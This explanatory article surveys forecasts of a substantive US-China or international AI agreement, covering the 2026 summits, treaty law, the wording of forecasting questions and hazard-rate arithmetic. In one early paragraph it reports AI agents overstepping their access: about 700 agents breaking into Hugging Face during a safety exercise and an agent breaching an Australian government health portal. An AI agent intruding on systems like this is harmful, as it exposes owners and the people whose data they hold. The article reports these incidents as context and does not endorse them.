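# Forecasts of when a substantive international AI agreement could arrive

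## What is being forecast, and where diplomacy stands

Forecasts of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) estimate whether governments will accept limits on the technology, and by when. They come from prediction markets, websites that pool volunteers' judgements, surveys of experts, and people who write scenarios or play out crises as games. Most concern a substantive agreement, meaning one between states that constrains what they or their companies may do with AI. Declarations of shared values and promises to talk do not qualify. By late November 2026 the United States and China, on which most of these forecasts depend, had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a line for warning each other of accidents, but the texts that followed their two autumn summits contained no limits on AI.

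People want to know when an agreement could arrive because their plans depend on it. A government that expects a treaty within three years has reason to start developing ways to inspect data centres now, while one that expects nothing for fifteen years has more reason to focus on domestic law and safeguards inside AI companies.

### The limits on offer

The most far-reaching proposals would halt AI development at some point. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In November 2026 VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quoted US Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

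Other proposals forbid particular uses of AI without restricting its development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do; a typical candidate is launching nuclear weapons. Some drafts instead cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a system, on the reasoning that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can examine software. More modest proposals include common technical standards, which Chinese President Xi Jinping requested at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and rules for telling another government when an AI system has caused trouble.

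A few willing states could adopt any of these among themselves, but forecasters look to the United States and China because they are the leading AI powers and people in each country cite the other as a reason to keep going. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. US President Donald Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both remarks. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explains that a common fear does not easily produce common action because both governments, though they want to avoid a catastrophe, have declared AI valuable in their competition. A treaty without one of them would leave that country free to develop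 AI without its limits, which would give the other a strong reason to stay out too.

Recent events support the common fear. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks online without step-by-step instruction) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

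Specialists differ on how the American lead in AI affects talks with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He suspects that the results of the September summit are already near the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, points out that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him leeway to approve discussions. They may both be right, since a president who feels ahead can agree to talk, while a narrow gap makes an actual limit a large sacrifice for whichever country accepts it. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 fits that pattern fairly well.

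### How an agreement comes to bind

In international law, a binding instrument, usually a treaty, creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it. A non-binding one, such as a summit communiqué, records political intentions, and a government that ignores it may lose face but breaks no law. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not on its title.

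A large treaty is normally signed, then ratified, and then enters into force. A state's representative signs the treaty to endorse its text. The state is not yet bound by the terms, but it should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state ratifies the treaty by formally accepting it, often after a domestic vote. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, although presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote. The treaty enters into force, or takes effect, once the conditions in its text are met, such as a minimum number of ratifications.

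A forecast can be right about one of these steps and wrong about a later one. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because it requires both countries to ratify it and neither has. A prediction in early 1996 that the two would sign such a ban before 2000 would have been right, but a prediction that the ban would be in force by 2000, or even by 2020, would have been wrong.

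A binding agreement can also set no limits. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow took effect the day it was signed, but it restricted no weapons. This matters for AI because a hotline is what the two governments have come closest to building.

### Forecasters and their scores

Before the November summit, Chan also predicted that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This may well be correct, but nobody can check it because it has no probability or deadline. Answers to forecasting questions can be checked because forecasters give a probability, and each question has a closing date and resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether it ends as Yes or No).

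The forecasts come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms, expert panels and superforecasters. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of six cents implies a probability of roughly 6%. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus collects and combines probability estimates without any trading. An expert panel is made up of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, who may have no forecasting experience. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on past questions, whatever their field. The term comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2011, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues singled out roughly the best 2% of their participants.

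The usual yardstick for such a record is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its common form it is the squared difference between the probability *p* that someone stated and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that the United States and China will sign a binding AI treaty by the end of a given year, and another gives 20%.

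| | No treaty (*o* = 0) | Treaty (*o* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 5% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |
| Forecast of 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.80² = 0.64 |

The lower forecast earns a slightly better score if no treaty comes and a much worse one if it does. Over many such questions, of which one in twenty resolves Yes, the accurate 5% forecast averages 0.0475, which is better than the 20% forecast's 0.07. But the result of a single treaty question reveals little about who judged better.

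### September 2026: what the two governments wrote down

The US-China AI talks began within trade negotiations held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported, citing China's commerce ministry, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed to run an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism, which they lead. The ministry said they held the first session during the negotiations.

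Xi's state visit to Washington overlapped with the end of those talks. Trump wrote on social media beforehand that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi put it differently at the White House, where he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

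Each government then published its own list of outcomes. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the corresponding lines of the White House fact sheet. The two texts agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

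The American and Chinese accounts differ in details. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, while the commerce ministry put it before the end of that month. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference in labels is harmless in itself, but it shows that relying on one account is risky, because one government can announce an agreement that does not appear in the other's.

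There is no such doubt about the dialogue and the channel, because both governments confirmed them in writing. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may do with AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A forecasting question about a substantive agreement would have stayed open after the summit.

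The channel was also little more than an intention. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked who would be at each end. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for the system to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His Brookings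 colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that both leaders should quickly be told of anything involving nuclear command systems. The published September texts do not settle any of these points.

### November 2026: what they said at Shenzhen and after

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

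Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his APEC remarks, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Xi asked that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted.

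A day later, on 20 November, Bessent made larger claims in an interview with the television channel CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records him giving the understanding two different scopes. The wider one has humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrower one requires only that no "major military operation" start without a human. The difference is large because most uses of AI in war, from choosing a target to routing supplies, fall well below a major operation. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks, and Xi's published sentence about human control does not mention the military.

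Oral agreements can bind states. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to a spoken assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish envoy. But that minister spoke for his own country, whereas the public evidence of China's consent is an American official's recollection. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must remain in human hands. Neither of Bessent's versions defines those decisions. If China confirmed the understanding in writing, it would be the nearest thing to a substantive agreement to come out of the two autumn summits.

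Trump made the other announcement on the same day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. Trump may see no conflict with what he had said the day before, since a bargain between two presidents differs from global regulation. His remark is weak evidence that he would accept some limit, but it doesn't indicate which one.

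The November exchange took place if the two leaders' discussion of AI that month counts. Reuters, NPR and VOA mention no second session between He and Bessent in their reports after the summit. This is some evidence that there wasn't one, because China's commerce ministry had announced the first AI session promptly in September, and on 19 November it announced that a new US-China Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier. Still, a session could have gone unpublicized or taken place in the last days of the month. The public record also does not show that the incident channel is operating. In the latest official description, from before the summit, Bessent indicated that the two sides were still setting it up.

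Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they are due to discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade mechanism and the same two men run both, a collapse of the truce would probably stall the dialogue too.

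## What should count as a substantive agreement

A forecasting question about an AI agreement has to specify the agreement's legal force, its parties, the activity it limits, how compliance is checked, how long it lasts, and the step at which it counts as having arrived. Otherwise, if Trump and Xi signed a page about AI in Miami in December, some forecasters could say they had been right and others that nothing had happened yet, and both could be correct because they had answered different questions.

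### What a definition has to settle

Question writers often use the word "treaty" to indicate that an agreement must be legally binding, but the word has two senses. In international law it covers almost any written agreement by which states intend to bind themselves, while in American constitutional usage it excludes executive agreements. A binding US-China deal on AI could well be an executive agreement, so a question about a "treaty" should state which sense applies.

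If a question doesn't specify which countries must sign, three countries without an AI industry could satisfy it by signing a binding ban on superintelligence, while the leading developers carried on as before. Naming the United States and China in the question avoids that problem but excludes any agreement between Europe and Japan.

Agreements also differ in the activity they limit. A cap on training, the computing work that creates a model, still lets companies sell the models they already have. A limit on deployment lets developers build a system but restricts how it is released or used. Governments may also restrict military uses, or research into better training methods. These limits do not substitute for one another. For example, a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches would not slow the training of new models.

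Verification is how governments check that others are complying with a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspectorate. If a forecasting question doesn't require verification, treaties that nobody can check will therefore count. These are easier to conclude because negotiators can skip one of their hardest subjects.

An agreement may run indefinitely, for a fixed term, or until one side gives notice. It may count as having arrived when it is announced, signed or ratified, or when it enters into force.

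### The wording of six questions

Metaculus hosts two questions about nearly the same event. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires both the United States and China to sign a treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be parties to one. Strictly, a state is a party only once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. If both countries signed an AI treaty that never entered into force, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the first question would resolve Yes and the second No.

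Both versions cover any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so a treaty could count without limiting development. Read literally, both would resolve Yes if the two governments bound themselves only to tell each other about large training runs.

The "party to" question has separate options for 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. Its title refers to treaties "in" those years, but Metaculus resolved the 2025 option No on 1 January 2025. The remaining options presumably also close at the start of their year, so a forecast for 2030 would cover only the period up to the end of 2029.

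A third Metaculus question, which had 144 forecasters in June 2026, is whether the United States and China will reach an agreement before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). This title is less strict about legal form, since "agreement" could include a non-binding political deal, but stricter about content, since an agreement only to monitor AI development would not limit it.

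*What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, included an option for an international treaty or agreement centred on AI. Manifold users write their own questions and normally decide how they resolve. When a trader asked whether a deal between any two states would count, the question's creator replied that an agreement must be legally binding and have at least three countries as signatories. The creator gave the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, and ruled out non-binding texts such as the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. A binding treaty between the United States and China alone would therefore not count.

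To resolve Yes, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires governments to adopt, before 2034, a halt to frontier training or a strict cap meant to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work. They must also back it with enforcement such as chip controls, inspections or sanctions. They don't need a treaty if they coordinate their national policies. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all join, or a smaller coalition must adopt the moratorium and threaten to enforce it against everyone else, with both diplomatic pressure and a credible prospect of escalation. Under the second option, the question can resolve Yes even if China refuses to take part.

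The last of the six, Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*, requires no restraint from anyone. An automated system generated it from a research paper. It is about whether official talks will produce a joint commitment to a shared technical test of AI risks by the end of 2027. The two governments must commit to a single named framework or specify the technical content of one they will develop together. They may publish separate documents if the texts are nearly identical and appear within 24 hours of each other. Promising to "work toward safety" or recognizing each other's separate standards is too vague to count.

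| Question | Legal form | Who must take part | Required content | Step that counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Signed" | Treaty | US and China | Controls or monitors AI development | Signature | Before 2025, 2030, 2035 or 2040 |
| "Party to" | Treaty | US and China | Controls or monitors AI development | Becoming parties | Same years |
| Frontier limit | Any agreement | US and China | Limits frontier AI development | Reaching agreement | Before 2029 |
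| Three-country treaty | Legally binding | Any three countries | Centred on AI | Signature | End of 2026 |
| Moratorium | Agreement or coordinated policies, binding or enforced | US, China, EU and UK, or a coalition that coerces the rest | Halt or strict cap, with enforcement | Adoption and public announcement | End of 2033 |
| Shared benchmark | Joint statement | US and China | One specific framework for testing AI | Coordinated publication with senior endorsement | End of 2027 |

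The table has no column for duration because neither the three Manifold texts nor the Metaculus titles set a minimum duration. Only the moratorium question requires verification or some other means of enforcement.

Because of these differences, the same agreement could resolve some questions Yes and leave others open. If the United States and China signed a binding cap on training in 2028, the "signed" and frontier-limit questions would resolve Yes. The moratorium question would stay open unless the EU and the United Kingdom joined or the two powers threatened outsiders, and the cap would not count as an international treaty under the three-country rule. If instead the United States and Europe adopted a moratorium and threatened to shut down Chinese projects, the moratorium question would resolve Yes and all three Metaculus questions would stay open.

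### Four real cases

The closest thing to an AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin think tank, describes it as the first binding international AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but China has not signed.

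The convention is still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed a single ratification in October 2026, made by the EU on 15 May. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after the October listing, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

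The convention also imposes only modest limits. It requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess whether some uses need a ban, but each party decides whether to impose one. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that signatories may interpret vague core terms such as "oversight" for themselves. Article 3 exempts national defence and most research on unreleased systems. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". With these exemptions, the convention does little to restrict the training of frontier models.

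The second case is nearly the opposite, a clear limit without legal force. On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that China had until then resisted saying so publicly. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged it the most significant result of bilateral AI talks whose other results were modest. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, but they only affirmed a need for human control and took on no legal obligations.

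The other two cases are the September 2026 incident channel, which both governments confirmed in writing, and the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions, for which the public evidence is Bessent's statement.

Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, which concerns a proposed treaty, counts only a sovereign state's deposited ratification, whether or not the treaty is in force. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters from Metaculus assessed a much looser class of event, possible confidence-building measures between the United States and China. Such measures are steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The table applies all eight definitions to the four cases and ignores deadlines, so that it compares only the kind of event.

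| Definition | Council of Europe convention | Biden-Xi statement | Incident channel | November understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Signed" | No: China has not signed | No: not a treaty | No: not a treaty | No: no text |
| "Party to" | No: not in force, China absent | No | No | No |
| Frontier limit | No: China absent | No: limits a use, not development | No: limits nothing | No: concerns military use |
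| Three-country treaty | Yes: 20 states have signed | No: two states, not binding | No | No |
| Moratorium | No | No | No | No |
| Shared benchmark | No | No | No | No |
| Ratified by a state | No: only the EU has ratified | No | No | No |
| US-China confidence-building measure | No: China absent | Yes | Yes | Unclear: China has not confirmed it |

The convention is the clearest case in which the rules give different results. Twenty states have signed it, which satisfies the three-country rule, but none has ratified it, so it fails the ratification rule. Someone could dispute even the Yes under the three-country rule by arguing that a treaty not yet in force binds nobody. The result is less clear still once the deadline is applied. The convention dates from 2024, which suggests No for a question about 2026. But Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed it during 2026, so a trader could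 argue that three countries signed a binding AI treaty that year. The question's author has promised to resolve ambiguities by best judgement, and would probably want a new treaty.

The Biden-Xi statement did not meet one definition of a substantive agreement, a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The 2025 option of the "party to" question, which used that definition, resolved No about six weeks after the Lima meeting. The statement was a success as a confidence-building measure.

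### The demanding end of the scale

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, have drafted an agreement far stricter than any of these cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban repeating that training run.

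A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make cheating easier to hide. To verify compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors continuing access to them. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of a governing council, and parties could respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting a dangerous project. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an annotated version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, denies countries outside the treaty any right to own chips that,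 if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but describe stages by which governments could build up to it. If the United States and China did adopt the full draft, the "signed" and frontier-limit questions would resolve Yes, and the moratorium question probably would too, because of the provisions against outsiders. The benchmark question probably would not, because a limit on computation is not a shared test of what a model can do. A Yes on an ambitious question therefore does not guarantee a Yes on a more modest one.

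### What a bare Yes leaves out

Two governments that accept the same cap may have very different ideas of when it should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, Finke (2026) examined conditions for raising the limit (relaxation conditions) and for ending the agreement altogether (termination conditions). Finke found that none of eight precedents, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, specifies when its purpose is fulfilled and the whole treaty lapses. They mostly deal with how an individual state may leave.

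A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while the danger remains. A test based on progress in AI safety would be more accurate, but governments might never agree on whether it had been met. As a compromise, Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals by the end of the five years, they would either extend the agreement for two years or end it.

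Individual states could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based this figure on a scenario where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction to date took around four months, so a shorter notice period would give members time to respond. Roughly 72% of a set of 86 international agreements had notice periods of at least four months.

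Suppose the United States and China bring an agreement with this clause into force in November 2028. The frontier-limit question then resolves Yes permanently. If one government gave notice in December, the limits could end by April 2029. The question would resolve the same way for the fifteen-year agreement that someone else had in mind.

A Yes also doesn't indicate whether anyone complies. Parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new emissions targets in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. Even if everyone obeys a cap on training compute, it may achieve less than hoped, since better data and algorithms would keep improving AI within the limit. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well, while Finke's scenario includes only the cap.

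### Strict or loose

Strict criteria let people tell afterwards who was right. The best criteria name an official record. The TAISC question uses the records of the depositary, the body that formally keeps a treaty's documents, and the Council of Europe refers states to its Treaty Office's chart for the AI convention. Secondary sources are less reliable. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* described the convention as enforceable by national laws or the European Court of Human Rights, although it was not yet in force. A question about entry into force could have resolved wrongly if it accepted such reports.

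But detailed criteria can go out of date. The benchmark question was written in April 2026, with the expectation that the talks would run through diplomats. It lists the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the National Security Advisor as the American officials who can endorse a text, and its Chinese list is similar. Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the dialogue, are on neither list. Both are senior enough to satisfy the general rule that cabinet-level officials must endorse the document, so a sensible judge would accept their signatures, but only after the kind of argument the lists were meant to prevent.

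Strict definitions can also miss progress made without a treaty. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants the US-China dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, favoured the September talks but warned against expecting a treaty from them. If the dialogue succeeded on those terms, with both governments sharing warnings and avoiding a crisis, every forecasting question about a treaty would still resolve No.

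That is a good reason to ask about risk reduction separately, but not to count a telephone line as an agreement. People who plan around a treaty want to know whether governments will give something up. A workable minimum is therefore a written text, acknowledged by both governments, in which each commits not to do a specific thing with AI, or not to let its companies do it. The incident channel fails this test because it forbids nothing, and the November understanding fails because it has no text. The Biden-Xi statement comes closest because it identifies something that neither side should do, but it falls short because the leaders affirmed a principle without making a commitment.

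Legal force, verification and duration are better handled as further questions than as extra conditions in the same one:

1. Will the United States and China publish such a text by a given date?
2. Will they do so, and will the text bind them under international law?
3. Will all of that happen, with a way for each to check on the other?
4. Will all of that happen, with the agreement in force and both countries still in it two years after the date?

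The first question is about a substantive agreement and the second about a binding one. Because each question adds a condition to the one before, a consistent forecaster's probabilities cannot rise from one question to the next. The largest drop shows which condition the forecaster thinks is hardest to meet. Someone who says 10%, 9%, 2% and 1% thinks the main obstacle is verification, the condition added by the third question. A single figure of 2% for "an AI treaty" would not show this.

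## Probabilities on forecasting platforms, and how to turn them into dates

Forecasters on public platforms consider a US-China limit on AI unlikely this decade. On 4 June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. The next day, a similar list on Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* showed that 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Some forecasts for similar events are much higher, but most of these come from fewer than thirty people, and one is a market price with no trades behind it.

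### The available figures

The "signed" and "party to" questions, which cover any US-China treaty that controls or monitors AI development, have the longest history. Both are in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions that one user moderates. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be* covers a weaker event, the creation of a body in which at least three G7 members take part.

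Manifold users have traded on several related events with play money called mana. One market, *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, includes a US-China treaty, binding or not, that relies on hardware mechanisms, which are chip features that let governments check or control how the chips are used. Another, *AI Singularity (props)*, includes a signed agreement between at least the United States and China to restrict frontier AI research because of the risk of extinction.

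| Event | Probability | Date | Source and size of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to a treaty | 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 | 8 October 2024 | Metaculus, number unknown |
| Same | 20%, 30%, 37% | December 2024 | Metaculus, number unknown |
| Same | 19%, 30%, 40% | July 2025 | Metaculus, number unknown |
| Same | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | August 2025 | Metaculus, 22 forecasters |
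| Treaty signed by US and China | 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035, 70% by 2040 | Late 2024 | Metaculus, number unknown |
| Same | 35%, 59%, 71% | 22 January 2025 | Metaculus, 19 forecasters |
| Same | 26%, 40%, 50% | August 2025 | Metaculus, 26 forecasters |
| US-China agreement to limit frontier AI | 9% before 2029 | 4 June 2026 | Metaculus, 144 forecasters |
| US-China treaty limiting AGI signed | 5% before 2030 | 5 June 2026 | Metaculus, 110 forecasters |
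| New AI safety organisation with three G7 countries | 35% before 2029 | 19 July 2026 | Metaculus, 86 forecasters |
| US-China agreement restricting frontier research | 6% before 2027 | 10 March 2026 | Manifold, 10 traders |
| Moratorium on frontier AGI development | 23% before 2034 | 25 March 2026 | Manifold, 9 traders |
| US-China treaty using hardware mechanisms | 34% by 2030 | 9 May 2026 | Manifold, 3 traders |
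| Shared US-China safety benchmark | 25% by the end of 2027 | 9 May 2026 | Manifold, no traders |

The trader counts for the hardware and research agreements cover the whole market, so even fewer people may have traded on the treaty option itself.

The 35% for a new safety organisation is the highest figure from a sizeable group, but the organisation would not have to limit AI. It could be a research body founded by three G7 countries without the United States or China. Metaculus users listed American opposition to AI safety agreements as making the organisation less likely, and said it would be more likely if AI disasters forced governments to cooperate. They also tagged "US opposes international AI oversight" as making it more likely, which looks like a mistake.

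A Metaculus question about a US-China AI treaty has already closed. In *US TikTok ban or forced sale?* (undated), eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The condition resolved Yes, and the treaty question resolved No.

All these figures predate the September summit, and forecasters have since come to expect faster progress in AI. In early June, Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI, a milestone short of full AGI, on 30 May 2028. By 26 October they expected it on 3 September 2027, almost nine months sooner. About 1,800 people had forecast this milestone, roughly sixteen times as many as had forecast the AGI treaty. Faster progress could frighten governments into an agreement or make them more determined to win the AI race, so it is unclear which way the treaty figures would have moved.

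Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known prediction exchanges, do not seem to have a real-money market on a US-China AI agreement. The public sites that have long forecast geopolitics do not seem to have a question on one either. The nearest question at Good Judgment Open (2025), a site connected with Tetlock's superforecasters, was about a US-China trade deal. It opened on 30 May 2025 and ended in under two weeks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which forecasts science and security questions for US government users, listed AI among its topics in March 2025, but the focus was on which countries would take the lead.

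### From a probability to a yearly rate

A 16% chance by 2030 and a 9% chance before 2029 are hard to compare when one forecast is ten months older than the other. The hazard rate puts them on the same scale. It is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* stays the same for *t* years, the chance of getting through all of them without an agreement is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The probability *P* of an agreement within that time is therefore

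*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

and, solving for the rate,

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*t*)

Take the 16% chance that both countries will be party to a treaty by 2030, which presumably means before 1 January 2030. That was about 4.4 years away in August 2025. The chance of no treaty was 84%, and 0.84^(1/4.4) is about 0.961, so the rate was 3.9% a year. (The 16% may date from as late as October, but the rate would still be about 4%.)

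The annual chance for the following five years applies only if no treaty has arrived by 2030. Out of 100 possible futures, 84 reach 2030 without a treaty, and nine of those get one before 2035. That is a 10.7% chance over five years, or 2.2% a year. Subtracting 16 from 25 and dividing by five gives 1.8% a year, which is too low because it includes the 16 futures that already have a treaty by 2030.

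The same method gives these yearly rates for the other forecasts that have several deadlines:

| Forecast | Until 2030 | 2030 to 2034 | 2035 to 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to, December 2024 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Party to, July 2025 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Party to, August 2025 | 3.9% | 2.2% | – |
| Signed, January 2025 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Signed, August 2025 | 6.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

The two larger groups of June 2026 were less optimistic. The 9% chance of a frontier limit before 2029 works out to 3.6% a year, and the 5% chance of an AGI treaty before 2030 to 1.4%. The treaty's lower rate makes sense, since a non-binding deal could satisfy the frontier-limit question. Manifold traders gave a research agreement a 6% chance with less than ten months left, which implied a higher rate of 7.3% a year.

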